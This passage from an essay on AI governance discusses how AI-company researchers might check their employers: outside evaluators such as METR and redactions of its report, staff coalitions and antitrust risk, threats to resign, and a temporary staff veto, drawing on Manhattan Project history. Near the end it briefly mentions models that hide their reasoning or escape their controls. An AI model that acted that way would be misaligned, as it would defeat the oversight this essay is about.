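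The channel is still only partly independent. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's November report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR acknowledged that the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

McCandlish defended Anthropic's cuts. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining what drives the acceleration could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. This would increase the risks that worry METR. That is a good reason not to publish everything, but a weaker one for keeping the full report from a few members of Congress who could read it in confidence. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

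Outside evaluators also give spies and thieves another target. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole a key to its account for some public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

An independent channel would be more useful to researchers if it informed legislators, who can overrule a company and otherwise depend on what the company tells them. A channel that led only to the researchers' own executives would do little, because the executives may already know the evidence and disagree about what it means. Byrnes heard Szilard's arguments in person and was not persuaded.

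### Coalitions across companies

Groves's travel and security rules made it very hard for the atomic scientists to organise across laboratories, but AI researchers can do so fairly easily. After Jacob Coxon resigned, staff at several companies discussed what to do in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to the New York Times article in The Irish Times. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments".

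A coalition could help researchers by raising *p*, because people are more willing to stop work if others will join them. Unlike a group within a single company, it could also lower *C*, because a two-month delay costs a company much less if its competitors face the same delay.

But the more a coalition coordinates companies, the greater its antitrust risk. Executives already fear that agreeing among themselves to slow down would break antitrust law. American law exempts much ordinary union activity, but the exemption is weaker when workers join with employers to restrict trade. It is unclear how a court would treat researchers who pressed several rival companies to slow down together. They would face less legal risk if they asked the government to set the same limits for everyone, which is roughly what the signers of the July letter did. But they would then depend on a president who has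 said he will not put the brakes on AI.

A coalition also has to agree on what its members will do. The July letter attracted more than a thousand signatures partly because it did not require anyone to slow down yet. By September, some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Executives have little reason to fear a signature that doesn't commit the signer to anything, so a small group that has agreed on when it will stop work may have more influence than a larger one that has only signed a statement.

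If a coalition of staff at Anthropic and OpenAI slowed their employers down, Chinese companies could carry on, and so could American ones with fewer worried employees. The delay might still be worthwhile if it gave the leading companies time to fix a dangerous model, but the coalition could not honestly promise that the whole field would wait.

### Leaving, or threatening to

Companies try hard to avoid losing researchers. Wiblin thinks staff objections and resignations, together with journalism and outside criticism, have achieved a remarkable amount for such modest effort. One reason he gives is that companies fear their employees will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent.

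The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that dissatisfied members of an organization can leave, which he called exit, or object from within, which he called voice. The threat of leaving can make an objection more effective, but a researcher who leaves gives up most of that influence. Rotblat's departure changed nothing at Los Alamos. If the most worried researchers leave first, the remaining staff will also be less likely to object. Mishkin encouraged those who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

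A threat to leave is most useful when researchers can afford to carry it out and the company knows exactly what would trigger it. Kokotajlo was willing to risk nearly $2 million, but most people would find that hard. Threats to leave are therefore more credible when contracts let staff keep the equity they have earned, whatever they say about the company. The 2023 letter from OpenAI staff had a clear trigger: they would leave unless the board reinstated Altman. Researchers could similarly agree beforehand to resign together if their company broke published safety conditions. None of the resignations over Google's Pentagon contract worked this way, because they came after the company had signed it.

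Where researchers go after leaving an AI company also matters. A researcher who moves to a competitor speeds up its work, while one who moves to a university, an evaluator or a government agency can help people trying to oversee the companies. Chandar and Frazier, who chose to stay outside the AI companies, worry that professors and students are leaving universities to join these companies, taking with them the expertise society needs to govern AI. But they also point out that company researchers use models months ahead of those available to the public. A researcher who leaves loses access to those models, so their knowledge of the most advanced systems soon goes out of date.

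### Should researchers have a veto?

Ralph Bard sat on the Interim Committee in 1945 but could not block its advice, and the scientists who advised against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could not block Truman's decision. If Burja and Lerangis are right that only decision-makers can reliably affect a decision, AI researchers need to be among the people who decide. A company could let its research staff elect someone who must consent before the company trains, uses or releases its most capable models.

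A veto might not help the dissenters. If the Manhattan Project had given its most eminent scientist a veto, that scientist would probably have been Oppenheimer, who would not have used it against the bombing. An elected representative might have acted differently, at least at the Met Lab, where 83 per cent of those polled wanted some kind of demonstration. Elections matter because executives who can choose which researcher holds the veto are likely to choose one who agrees with them.

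Another question is whether unelected researchers should have such power at all. They are a small and often wealthy group, many own shares in their company, and the public cannot remove them. Wiblin objects to Anthropic's draft bill because it would leave decisions that could endanger everyone to a handful of people at one company, a cabinet secretary and a single judge. Including an elected researcher would not make this arrangement much more democratic.

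But nobody elected Altman or Amodei either. Gibbons compares their power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to make that decision, and that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first. A researcher with a veto would be a second person of this kind, able to stop a release but not to order one.

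The case for a temporary veto is much stronger than the case for a permanent one. Henry Smyth argued in 1949 that the government could more easily reverse a decision to hold back than a decision to go ahead at full speed. A staff representative could have the power to halt a training run or release for a fixed period, but would have to give the evidence to a public authority, which would then decide. Under Anthropic's draft bill, government orders to halt a model would similarly expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. A large company could bear a halt of that length, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after announcing that it was shelving GPT-6.1.

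Even a temporary veto might make a careful company lose ground to a careless one, and the staff might use it to bargain over other things. The United States also has no authority with the expertise and legal power to take over the decision when the halt ends. Until it has one, the executives would still make the decision, just 45 days later, though the objection would be on record and a regulator would have the evidence.

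A veto should also cover only what researchers know better than other people. They can judge whether a model hides its reasoning or escapes its controls, which executives and officials often cannot. But they have no special expertise in how much risk the public should accept or which wars a government should fight. A researcher who thinks a military contract is immoral can refuse to work on it and try to persuade others to do the same, but has no more right than any other citizen to decide whether the army may use the model.
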